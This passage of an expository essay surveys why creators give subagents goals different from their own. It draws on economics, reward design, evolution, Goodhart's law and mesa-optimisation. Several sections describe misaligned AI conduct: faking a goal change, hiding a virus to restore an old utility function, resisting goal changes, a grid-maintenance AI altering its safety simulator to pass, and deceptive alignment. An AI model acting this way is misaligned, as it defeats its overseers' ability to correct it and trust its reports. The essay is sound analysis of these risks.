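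The drawback is that such a banker does less to counter recessions. When an unforeseen shock lowers employment, a banker with the public's preferences offsets half of the fall, while the stricter banker offsets only a fifth. Rogoff concluded that the public should appoint someone who gives inflation extra weight, but not someone who cares only about inflation.

### An agent that changes itself

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this reasoning to an AI system that is its own creator. Their example is a system that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes half the weight, because it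 expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would want to make such a change:

1. The agent expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function.
2. The agent cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues expect a system far more powerful than everyone around it to keep its goals, because it does not meet the second condition. Like Omohundro, they make an exception for an agent that gets utility from the change of goals itself.

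The duopoly example supports the third condition. Suppose the owner secretly hires the manager with the bonus of 3. The rival still produces 4, the manager produces 5.5, the price drops to 2.5, and the owner earns 13.75 instead of 16. If the rival does not react, the owner does best with a faithful manager. Ritz reports that Katz (1991) criticised the theory of strategic delegation for assuming that everyone can see managers' contracts. Fershtman and Judd argue that contracts last long enough for rival managers to learn each other's incentives from experience.

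A creator can benefit from giving its subagent a somewhat different utility function even if others might not observe it. Suppose there is an even chance that news of the bonus leaks before production starts, and both managers know whether it has. The best bonus for a single delegating owner is then about 1.4, compared with 3 if the news is certain to leak.

The rival, though, responds to its belief about the manager. If the owner could trick the rival into expecting an output of 6 while keeping a faithful manager, the owner would earn 20.25, more than it would from a real change. Miller and colleagues accept that an agent would rather fake a change than make one, but they expect other agents to know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. So when others cannot be fooled, observability is necessary, but only for gains that depend on their reactions.

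An agent can also do worse because others can read it easily. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that defends a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy the castle if he knows it is weak, leave it alone if he knows it is strong, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. If the attacker can see that the system cannot lie, the system will announce a strong castle, so he can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the system loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 1 when the fields are raided, it loses an average of 5 if it is honest but only 1 if it is known to lie.

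### Appointments that can be undone

Making the appointment visible is not enough if the creator can later overrule the manager. Once the rival has settled on an output of 3, the first owner would want the manager to produce 4.5 units instead of 6. A rival that expects this change will produce 4 from the start, so the appointment achieves nothing.

Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Betting with many people would make this harder. Schelling also imagined institutions that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

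Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system about to rewrite its utility function might first hide a virus near its code that will later restore the old one. The rewritten system does not want this, so it has to spend resources looking for a virus that its earlier self may have planted. Other agents also know that there might be a virus, so they trust the change less.

A commitment that nobody can undo is dangerous when both sides make one. If two people must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, someone who would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such people will get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own, they are stuck with incompatible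 demands.

### Altered goals that leave no creator worse off

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses altered goals to make conflict less harmful for everyone. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every creator at least as well off as under the original ones, however the representatives would have played.

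In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can raise an army to take the desert or only to defend the country's existing territory. Without an army, it can send the country's leader to claim the desert or make no claim. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default neither commission considers the unarmed options. If both invade, they fight a war and each country loses 3.

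The parliaments can do better by telling their commissions to use only the unarmed options and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were a war.

| What the commissions do by default | Worth to the countries | What they do under the new instructions | Worth to the commissions | Worth to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | −3, −3 | Both send leaders | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
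| One invades | 2, 0 | One sends a leader | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither invades | 1, 1 | Neither makes a claim | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same game as before with different labels, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless clash that they dislike as much as war. The parliaments do not need to guess how likely war was. If each commission would have invaded with probability 1/4, for instance, the new instructions are worth an extra 0.25 to each country.

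Each country must make its instructions public, and they must apply only if the other country gives the same ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and gain 5 while the neighbour lost 5.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a related idea called a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the agent's own, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new goal. If the threat fails and the other side carries it out, the original goal is unharmed. Miller and colleagues describe a variant in which a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

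A country that no longer fears war may be tempted to tell its commission to be more aggressive, just as insured people may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the other side to agree only if taking part does not encourage higher demands, and considers how to ensure this an open question.

There are also other ways to get such an improvement, and they may be better than altering goals. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, let the players' programs bargain as usual and then replace any wasteful result with one that is better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players settle the dispute in a "token game", where they first commit to real actions and payments that depend on which symbols they choose, and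 then choose the symbols.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements more often than altered utility functions, and the gains were larger. One reason is that altered utility functions generally need spare options that nobody would choose by default, like the unarmed ones in the desert. Altered utility functions did have one advantage, which was that when several safe improvements were available, the players tended to have an easier bargaining problem in choosing among them.

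### Good agents with the wrong goals

An owner who wants a manager with different goals still wants a competent one. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure alignment and capability separately in games where several creators each leave all decisions to their own agent. They measure alignment by putting the creator's and agent's utility functions on a common scale and finding the distance between them. The score runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. They measure capability by how close an agent comes to its best reply to the other agents, judged by its own utility function.

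They add two measures for the agents as a group, one for how similar the agents' preferences are and one for how well the agents cooperate. They prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same.

The manager with the bonus of 3 is fully capable but imperfectly aligned. A manager who shared the owner's goals but overestimated the price by 3 would also produce 6 units, and a rival that knew this would react the same way. The owner benefits because the manager predictably overproduces, and a different utility function is one way to cause this. It is probably more dependable than a false belief, which the manager would correct on seeing the sales figures.

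Sourbut and colleagues prove that creators can lose nearly everything that cooperation could have brought them, even when their agents are perfectly aligned with them and respond optimally to each other. The loss is smaller in the duopoly, where two faithful managers earn 16 for each owner but would have earned 18 for each if they had agreed to produce 3 units each.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the creators' average utility can fall short of the best possible. The limit rises as alignment, capability or cooperation gets worse. In their simulations of random games, the creators did better on average as each measure improved. But an upper limit does not imply that misalignment always does harm, and in the price competition above both owners gained from misaligned managers. That gain comes from how creators respond to each other's choice of agent, which Sourbut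 and colleagues did not focus on.

### The creator's own function still decides

Defenders of goal preservation can reply that in all these cases the creator's own utility function selects the subagent, just as it did when Omohundro's chess robot accepted checkers. Miller and colleagues' first condition shows that they agree. The owner appoints the eager manager because doing so gives the owner 18 rather than 16, and would go back to a faithful manager if the rival stopped reacting. These cases also don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because modification independence fails here, as it did with the Bribal Cat.

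But accepting this reply means giving up the prediction that a rational creator will pass on its utility function, because whether it does so depends on who is watching and how they will respond. The reply also covers only the choice of subagent. Once created, the subagent decides by its own function, and it may make further changes that its creator would have hated.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To build trust, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without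 paperclips, after changing its utility function twice, each time for a good reason.

An agent that adopts a new utility function to influence others could protect itself by including a rule against any later change that would be bad according to its original function. But the more easily the agent can block or reverse later changes for the sake of its old goal, the less reason an ally has to rely on the new one.

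Miller and colleagues think that if many equally advanced systems fight over scarce resources and cannot agree to hold back, each may have to give up nearly all of its original goals to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. In Fershtman and Judd's model, competition has the opposite effect, because managers become pure profit-maximisers as the number of firms grows. When more firms are added to the duopoly example, the best bonus falls from 2.4 with two firms to about 1.07 with ten and about 0.12 with a hundred.

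The two models differ in how much reason others have to respond to an agent's utility function. Miller and colleagues pair each system with one partner at a time, and the partner looks at the system's utility function before deciding whether to cooperate. A firm in a large market can hardly affect its price, and no single rival has much reason to care what the firm's manager wants.

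## The case for giving a limited subagent a different objective

A creator can gain from giving a subagent a different goal even when no other agent reacts to that goal. The argument for passing on the same utility function assumed that each candidate subagent finds the best option according to its own utility function. Many subagents can't do this, because they plan only a few steps ahead or see only part of their surroundings. The creator may do better with a subagent that pursues a simpler goal competently than with one that pursues the creator's goal badly.

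Suppose a forager can eat 1 unit of food per step where it stands, or cross two barren steps to an orchard and eat 5 units per step there. Its creator wants it to eat as much as possible in 100 steps. The forager looks only one step ahead, so it compares 1 for eating with 0 for walking, stays where it is, and eats 100 units. If the creator adds a bonus of 2 to the forager's objective for each step towards the orchard, the forager compares 1 for eating with 2 for walking and sets off. It walks for 2 steps and eats for 98, for a total of 490 units.

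The creator cares only about food, so it doesn't value the bonus itself. A forager that could plan all 100 steps would have gone to the orchard without the bonus.

### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers usually make the reward express exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the two as separate. The designer has an objective F, which scores each possible history h of the agent's life, and the agent has a reward R, which it tries to collect. For a given kind of agent, range of environments and set of candidate rewards, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected score:

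R\* = the R that maximises E[F(h) | the agent pursues R]

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis include the designer's objective among the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than that objective. They expect the optimal reward to do better for many limited agents, but not for an agent without limits.

In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms on a three-by-three grid. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see the worm until reaching it, and does not remember which corridors it has searched.

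The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues searched over reward functions that combine a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. They then ran each type of bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
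|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Given the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as worms. The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one acting at random, probably because it kept returning to where it had last eaten, the one place where the next worm never appears.

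In another experiment, the bird could see everything but planned only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that planned 8 steps ahead did as well with the designer's objective as with any other reward, and no reward helped a bird that did not plan at all. For birds in between, a better reward sometimes helped as much as two or more extra steps of planning. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the problem to teams, which can do better when each member has its own reward than when all members pursue the team's.

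The best reward for an agent depends on what the agent can do, so it may change as the agent learns. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that keeps adjusting an agent's reward during its lifetime to raise the designer's score. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes a derivation in which the designer first penalises only the worst action and gives every other action the maximum reward. Once the agent has dropped that action, the designer penalises the two worst, and so on. The first of these rewards values the second-worst action as much as the best, so it is useful only because the designer soon replaces it.

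### A different reward with the same goal

Some changes to an agent's reward leave its goal as it was. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a class of such changes in 1999, now known as potential-based reward shaping. As Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

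γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of events, each potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the one it loses on leaving. If the agent starts in state s₀ and continues indefinitely with γ below 1, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever it does. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the score of every possible future. This is the harmless change from U to U + b, so the agent has the same utility function as before, and Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it.

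To shape the forager's reward, the creator could give its starting place a potential of 0, the barren ground 2 and the orchard 4. Without discounting, each step towards the orchard earns 2 and each step back loses 2. In a run of fixed length, the potential has to count as 0 at the end for the gains and losses to cancel. The forager still goes to the orchard and collects 490. With shaping, it earns nothing for a round trip between two squares, whereas under the original bonus it could have earned 2 each time.

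Shaping changes the forager's behaviour because the forager cannot work out the future for itself. Wiewiora proved that, for several common learning methods, shaping has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Shaping therefore gives the forager a better idea of what lies ahead without changing its goal. Wrong potentials would mislead it, so if the orchard were dead and the potentials stayed the same, the forager would walk there and starve rather than leave.

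Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, worked out when shaping is enough. If an agent's only limit is how far it looks ahead, a potential equal to the true future value of each state corrects the problem completely, so the forager did not need a different goal. But some planners also estimate values from a small sample of possible futures, which introduces errors at every stage of a plan. An unrestricted reward can favour one of two routes with the same start and end, which a potential cannot do because it adds the same total to both. In the paper's experiments, planners that sampled in this way did better with unrestricted rewards.

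Shaping based on what the worm-hunting bird could observe would not have helped it either. The bird already planned without a depth limit, but its model of the world was faulty, and shaping would not have changed which plan was best in that model. The bird needed either a memory or a real taste for novelty.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that curiosity bonuses can change which policy is optimal. It cites the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for novelty stays in front of a screen of random noise. Designers often accept this kind of risk. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used direct bonuses, without shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In that study, shaping hardly sped up learning, but it made the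 results less sensitive to the size of the extra rewards.

### Evolution as a designer of goals

Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, but it has produced creatures that want food and company. Singh and colleagues treated fitness as the designer's objective and searched for the rewards that would maximise it. In one experiment, a simulated animal gained fitness only from eating and could not eat while thirsty. Food and water were in different corners of a grid, and their positions varied from one life to the next.

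Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on simulated animals that lived for 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst, although drinking didn't directly add to fitness. The penalty had to be about the right size, because animals did not eat often enough when avoiding thirst was too rewarding. The best reward function reflected the fact that water helps in all these worlds, but each animal still had to learn where its own water was.

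Economists have derived similar results mathematically. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent that can accept or refuse a risky chance to eat. It reproduces with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It has only noisy signals of these probabilities, and it must interpret all of them by the same rule, however reliable they are. Reproducing has a utility of 1 and eating has a utility of y in itself, so the agent accepts when y plus its estimate of p − q is above 0.

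If the agent interprets its signals perfectly, the best value of y, the extra utility it gets from eating, is 0, and it should care only about descendants. If it always underestimates the advantage of eating by 0.1, a y of 0.1 makes it eat exactly when eating helps. When its errors vary, the best y depends on the cases where the agent is almost undecided, because a small extra utility doesn't change its choice in the others. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite Arthur Robson's argument that an agent that valued only descendants would have too few births to learn from, and could not discover in time which foods were useful.

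Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe Nature as a principal that chooses a utility function for an individual. Suppose ancestral experience suggests that the best amount to eat is 10, while the individual's own observations suggest 6. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is 9. An individual that wants only offspring and lacks the ancestral evidence will eat 6. Rayo and Robson show how a taste can make up for the missing evidence. In this example the utility function is

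U = y − 3(x − 10)²

where x is the amount eaten and y is the number of offspring, which falls with the square of the distance between x and the truly best amount. The individual then eats 9. If it already had all the evidence, the best utility function would be y alone.

In this model, tastes have more influence where ancestral evidence is more reliable than the individual's own. Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are more dangerous overall. People rarely have a good reason to approach a bear but often have one to cross a river, so they need to judge rivers for themselves.

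Both models assume that selection can shape tastes more easily than it can supply knowledge. This is plausible for genes, which can make fat taste good but can hardly give a newborn knowledge of nutrition. A human designer can often tell a subagent the facts, and then has less reason to change its goals.

The models also assume that selection has found the best tastes. Rayo and Robson call their principal a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, which they do not model. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulated such a process and found that rewards stopped evolving when there was too much food. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than rewards for normal foods. This suggests that selection shapes a taste less precisely when survival depends less on it.

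Tastes that once improved fitness can stop doing so when conditions change. With contraception, people can satisfy a desire for sex without having children, and in recent history fertility fell as incomes rose. Writers on AI often use this mismatch as an analogy for learned systems that end up with goals nobody intended. The separate point of the economic models is that wanting food, rather than descendants, could still be the best way to produce descendants in the conditions where that taste evolved.

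### Narrow tasks under supervision

A creator can also make a subagent's job easier by giving it a small part of the creator's goal. For example, a shop might run a purchasing program whose only objective is to buy boxes as cheaply as possible. This works well if the program has a fixed budget and can choose only between suppliers the shop has approved, because it then has no opportunity to act on any difference between its objective and the shop's.

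If the shop also lets the program negotiate quality, it will agree to flimsy boxes to save money. If the shop switches to paper bags, the program will keep trying to buy boxes, and only the shop's power to cancel its orders will stop it. Limits like these make the narrow objective safe, but a rule broad enough to exclude every harmful purchase will probably exclude some good ones too.

Supervision also takes resources. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a principal that oversees two agents, one that solves problems and one that audits the solver's work. The principal's objective depends on how the agents behave, not on the rewards it uses to influence them. The best outcome for the principal is that the solver behaves well and the auditor doesn't audit it, because audits are resource-intensive. The principal adjusts both agents' rewards in an outer loop, and the agents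 adapt to those rewards in an inner loop. Neither agent has to share the principal's objective, but the principal has to keep monitoring how they respond.

### When the subagent becomes more capable

The forager shows how a useful reward can become harmful. Suppose the creator had chosen a bonus of 12 instead of 2 for each step towards the orchard. The one-step forager would still walk to the orchard and collect 490. Any bonus above 1 has this effect, so no test on this forager could show that 12 is too high.

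If the forager learns to plan all 100 steps, it still does best by eating in the orchard when the bonus is 2. When the bonus is 12, it can average 6 a step by stepping back and forth, compared with 5 for eating, so it earns 612 in bonuses and collects no food. With the same reward, the short-sighted forager collected 490 units of food because it could not plan far enough ahead to find this strategy.

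Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this problem is general. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect measure of how good outcomes are. An agent acting at random is mostly harmless, because doing great damage takes skill. Their example is an AI system that maintains an energy grid's software and scores well by reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable system might loosen the thresholds that trigger them and then alter the simulator so that the software still passes. An incompetent system could not get such changes accepted.

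They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than one that knows nothing, unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. The objective has to cover a very large number of alternatives, because the agent may be unable to bring about a single specified good outcome. They also prove that even an objective with very little information can improve on the starting point if the designer limits how strongly the agent optimises it, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

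The catastrophe result depends on how much an agent can infer about one outcome's value from another's. The main theorem assumes that it can infer nothing. A second version lets the agent generalise within known groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Real preferences are probably more regular than this, so a safe objective may need much less information than the theorems require. The forager's problem does not depend on these assumptions, because it arises whenever a better planner finds a way to collect the bonus without the food.

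In the experiments with the worm-hunting bird, a special reward stopped helping once the bird could plan well enough. This suggests that a creator could gradually replace a subagent's special reward with the creator's own objective as the subagent improves. If the creator used shaping, the goal doesn't need to change, because the subagent already has the creator's utility function and will pursue it better as it improves.

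A subagent with a truly different goal may resist having that goal changed, as Omohundro's chess robot resisted learning checkers. If the forager gives up the bonus of 12 after it has learned to plan ahead, it will walk to the orchard and eat. Its current reward function scores that future at 514 (490 for food and 24 for the walk), compared with 612 for pacing. The creator therefore needs to remove the bonus before the forager can prevent it, or keep the power to overrule the forager.

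## The case that differences arise against the creator's wishes

A creator may want a subagent that shares its utility function and still end up with one that optimises a different one. This is value drift, and Demski and Garrabrant call the task of avoiding it "robust delegation". They write that the creator has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but that the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent.

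*Robust Delegation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons why it is hard to make a subagent that shares its creator's goals. The creator may not understand its own goals well enough to write them out exactly. And a subagent is useful only if it can learn and act on its own, so the creator can't settle every choice in advance. Royal families face a similar problem with their heirs, and so do founders whose organisations later lose sight of their purpose.

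### A goal stated through a proxy

A creator that cannot state its utility function exactly has to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what it wants. A shop that wants satisfied customers might reward its courier for high ratings. Goodhart's law describes the danger: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law began as a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Marklund and colleagues present their theorem about very capable agents with imperfect objectives as a formal version of the law.

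MIRI distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can fail. In regressional failure, the proxy is partly luck, so the courier with the best rating is usually a little worse than its rating suggests. In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In extremal failure, the correlation holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it. For example, faster deliveries please customers until the courier rushes so much that it damages the parcels. In adversarial failure, the courier manipulates the proxy, for example by writing its own reviews. MIRI expects these failures to appear roughly in this order as optimisation gets stronger, so a proxy that works well for a weak subagent may still fail for a strong one.

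How badly a proxy fails depends on how large its errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error, when an optimiser keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores. Selecting harder keeps helping if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selecting harder stops helping and then does harm. For example, if a few couriers are outstanding and ratings are never off by more than half a star, the shop should hire the top-rated courier. If couriers can buy a thousand fake reviews, the top rating is probably the result of fake reviews.

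One response is to optimise less. A "quantiliser" picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a range of actions that its designer trusts on average. If the proxy's average error over the whole range is c, the expected overestimate for the chosen action is at most c/f, because at worst all the error lies in that fraction. With an average error of 0.02, choosing from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 0.2, and choosing from the top hundredth limits it to 2. But MIRI notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilisers, so this safeguard may be lost when it delegates.

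### Picking the wrong candidate

A creator that selects its subagent from a pool of candidates has to rely on tests, which contain errors. Suppose a faithful candidate is worth 8 to the creator and an unfaithful one is worth 7.5. A test independently overstates or understates each candidate's worth by 1, with equal chances. The creator picks the unfaithful candidate when the test overstates its worth and understates the faithful one's, which happens a quarter of the time.

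Now suppose there are nine unfaithful candidates. At least one of them is almost certain to be lucky, so the creator chooses wrongly nearly every time the faithful candidate is unlucky. That happens half the time, so searching more widely has doubled the risk. The winner's score also nearly always overstates its worth by 1, because the winner has nearly always been lucky. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, also known as the optimiser's curse.

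A creator that knows how its test goes wrong can correct for the errors. In an example from MIRI, true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the test adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. Scores of 11.2 and −8.5 then almost certainly correspond to true values of 1.2 and 1.5, so the candidate with the far lower score is almost certainly better. But the correction requires a good model of the errors, and the calculation is often too hard.

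### Training that produces another goal

Developers of machine learning systems write a training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. They don't write a goal into the finished system directly. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what happens if the trained system is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and its objective the base objective.

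Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to refer to a neural network itself, and warn that it does not mean a subagent inside the network. The training algorithm is usually a simple procedure, not an agent that decides to build another. In such a case, the creator is the developer, who uses training as a tool, and the subagent is the trained network.

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π for its policy. If the network plans perfectly, two maximisations take place:

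θ\* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first line contains the network's policy but not its objective. Training therefore selects for good behaviour in the training environment, whatever objective produces it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching the doors in a set of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent with the objective of reaching doors and an agent with the objective of reaching red things would both earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would competently navigate to the furniture.

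More varied mazes would fix this example, but some ambiguities remain even when the training data show what is being rewarded. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that values pressing the button behaves exactly like one that values the light, so training cannot favour either.

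Training may even favour the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good proxy reduces the computation a network must do, because the training process has already identified what leads to the base objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain makes this calculation unnecessary. A limited forager gets the same advantage from a taste for walking to the orchard, but nobody chose the network's proxy, and the developer may not know that it exists.

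A network may also behave well because two faults cancel out. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it cleans up. It cleans diligently until it learns the truth. Correcting a courier's false beliefs makes it more useful if it shares the shop's goal, but correcting this robot's belief makes it worse. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about what they call deceptive alignment, in which the network understands what training rewards and complies to further a different goal later.

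Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Goodhart's law mostly concerns the outer alignment problem, which is the gap between the developer's intentions and the base objective. A developer can solve either problem and still fail at the other. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a complete theory of when trained systems become optimisers or which objectives they acquire. They offered human evolution as an analogy but did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The maze and lamp examples show that a system can score well in training and still have a different goal, but they don't show how often this happens.

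### Components at cross purposes

A single agent can also contain parts with different goals. In a deliberately crude example from MIRI, an epistemic subsystem has the goal of forming accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the instrumental subsystem becomes far more capable than the epistemic one, its easiest way to score well may be to deceive it. Similarly, a delivery firm's sales department might meet its targets by misleading the accountants.

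A LessWrong commenter on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) asked how an epistemic subsystem could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that a subsystem whose goal is to make its beliefs match the world might first distort those beliefs slightly, to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It could then make the world easier to predict by destroying everything surprising. He thought this scenario unrealistic, and expected real failures to go in a more random direction. David Manheim gave the less exotic example of a self-driving car, which should not hit a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour to find out how dangerous that is.

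MIRI advises against relying on the parts of an agent being equally powerful, or on the whole agent being able to outwit them. MIRI also explains why agents end up with parts that have their own goals. Splitting up a task creates parts with narrow goals, like the stair-builder, and it may be hard to ask a part to "do X" without in effect asking it to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing X. When an agent doesn't know how to split up a problem any further, it has to search for solutions by trial and error, and the search may turn up an optimiser with a goal of its own.

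Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the argument seems to assume subagents have long-term goals. A subagent could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or only by normal methods. When Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good without thinking about how it serves his wider aims. But he doesn't recheck every word or squeeze as much information as possible into each sentence, as someone who cared only about good posts might.

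Nobody in the thread answered Shah directly, but Manheim did respond to a related objection from a commenter called nostalgebraist. One of nostalgebraist's own machine learning models could only choose which items from a list to show to a user, so nostalgebraist argued that even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little harm. Manheim replied that the problem arises because the larger system cannot pass its full objective to the part, however intelligent the part is.

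Manheim and the pair of nostalgebraist and Shah can both be right, because Manheim explains why the part's utility function will differ from that of the whole, while nostalgebraist and Shah explain why the resulting loss may be small. Their remedy works best for parts that someone designed, since a designer can set a time limit or restrict a channel. It helps less against an optimiser that emerges from a search, because nobody has yet decided what its limits should be.

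### Small errors in an agent that rewrites itself

Even an agent that starts with exactly the right goal may drift if it modifies itself imperfectly. Everitt and colleagues had proved that a perfect optimiser with foresight loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but gave the agent one of four small imperfections:

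- An ε-optimiser chooses actions whose expected discounted utility may fall short of the best by up to ε.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent's probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*.

They then asked how much expected utility the agent might be losing at step t, measured from that step onwards. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can lose is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

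| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | ε/γ^(t−1), but at most 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, 10 from step 45 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong probabilities | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 1.65 at every step |
| Too much discounting | about (2γ\*^k − 1)/(1 − γ\*), where γ^k = 1/2 | γ\* = 0.99: about 87 out of 100 at every step |

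Only the first limit grows with time. Suppose an ε-optimiser with ε = 0.1 plans a series of rewrites under which its later versions will earn 1 at each step for 44 steps and then nothing for ever. At the first step, discounting reduces the value of everything after step 44 to 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. This is less than 0.1, so the plan is good enough. But at step 45 the agent is losing all 10 units it could still have earned. By then the original policy is no longer running, and its replacement doesn't correct the mistake.

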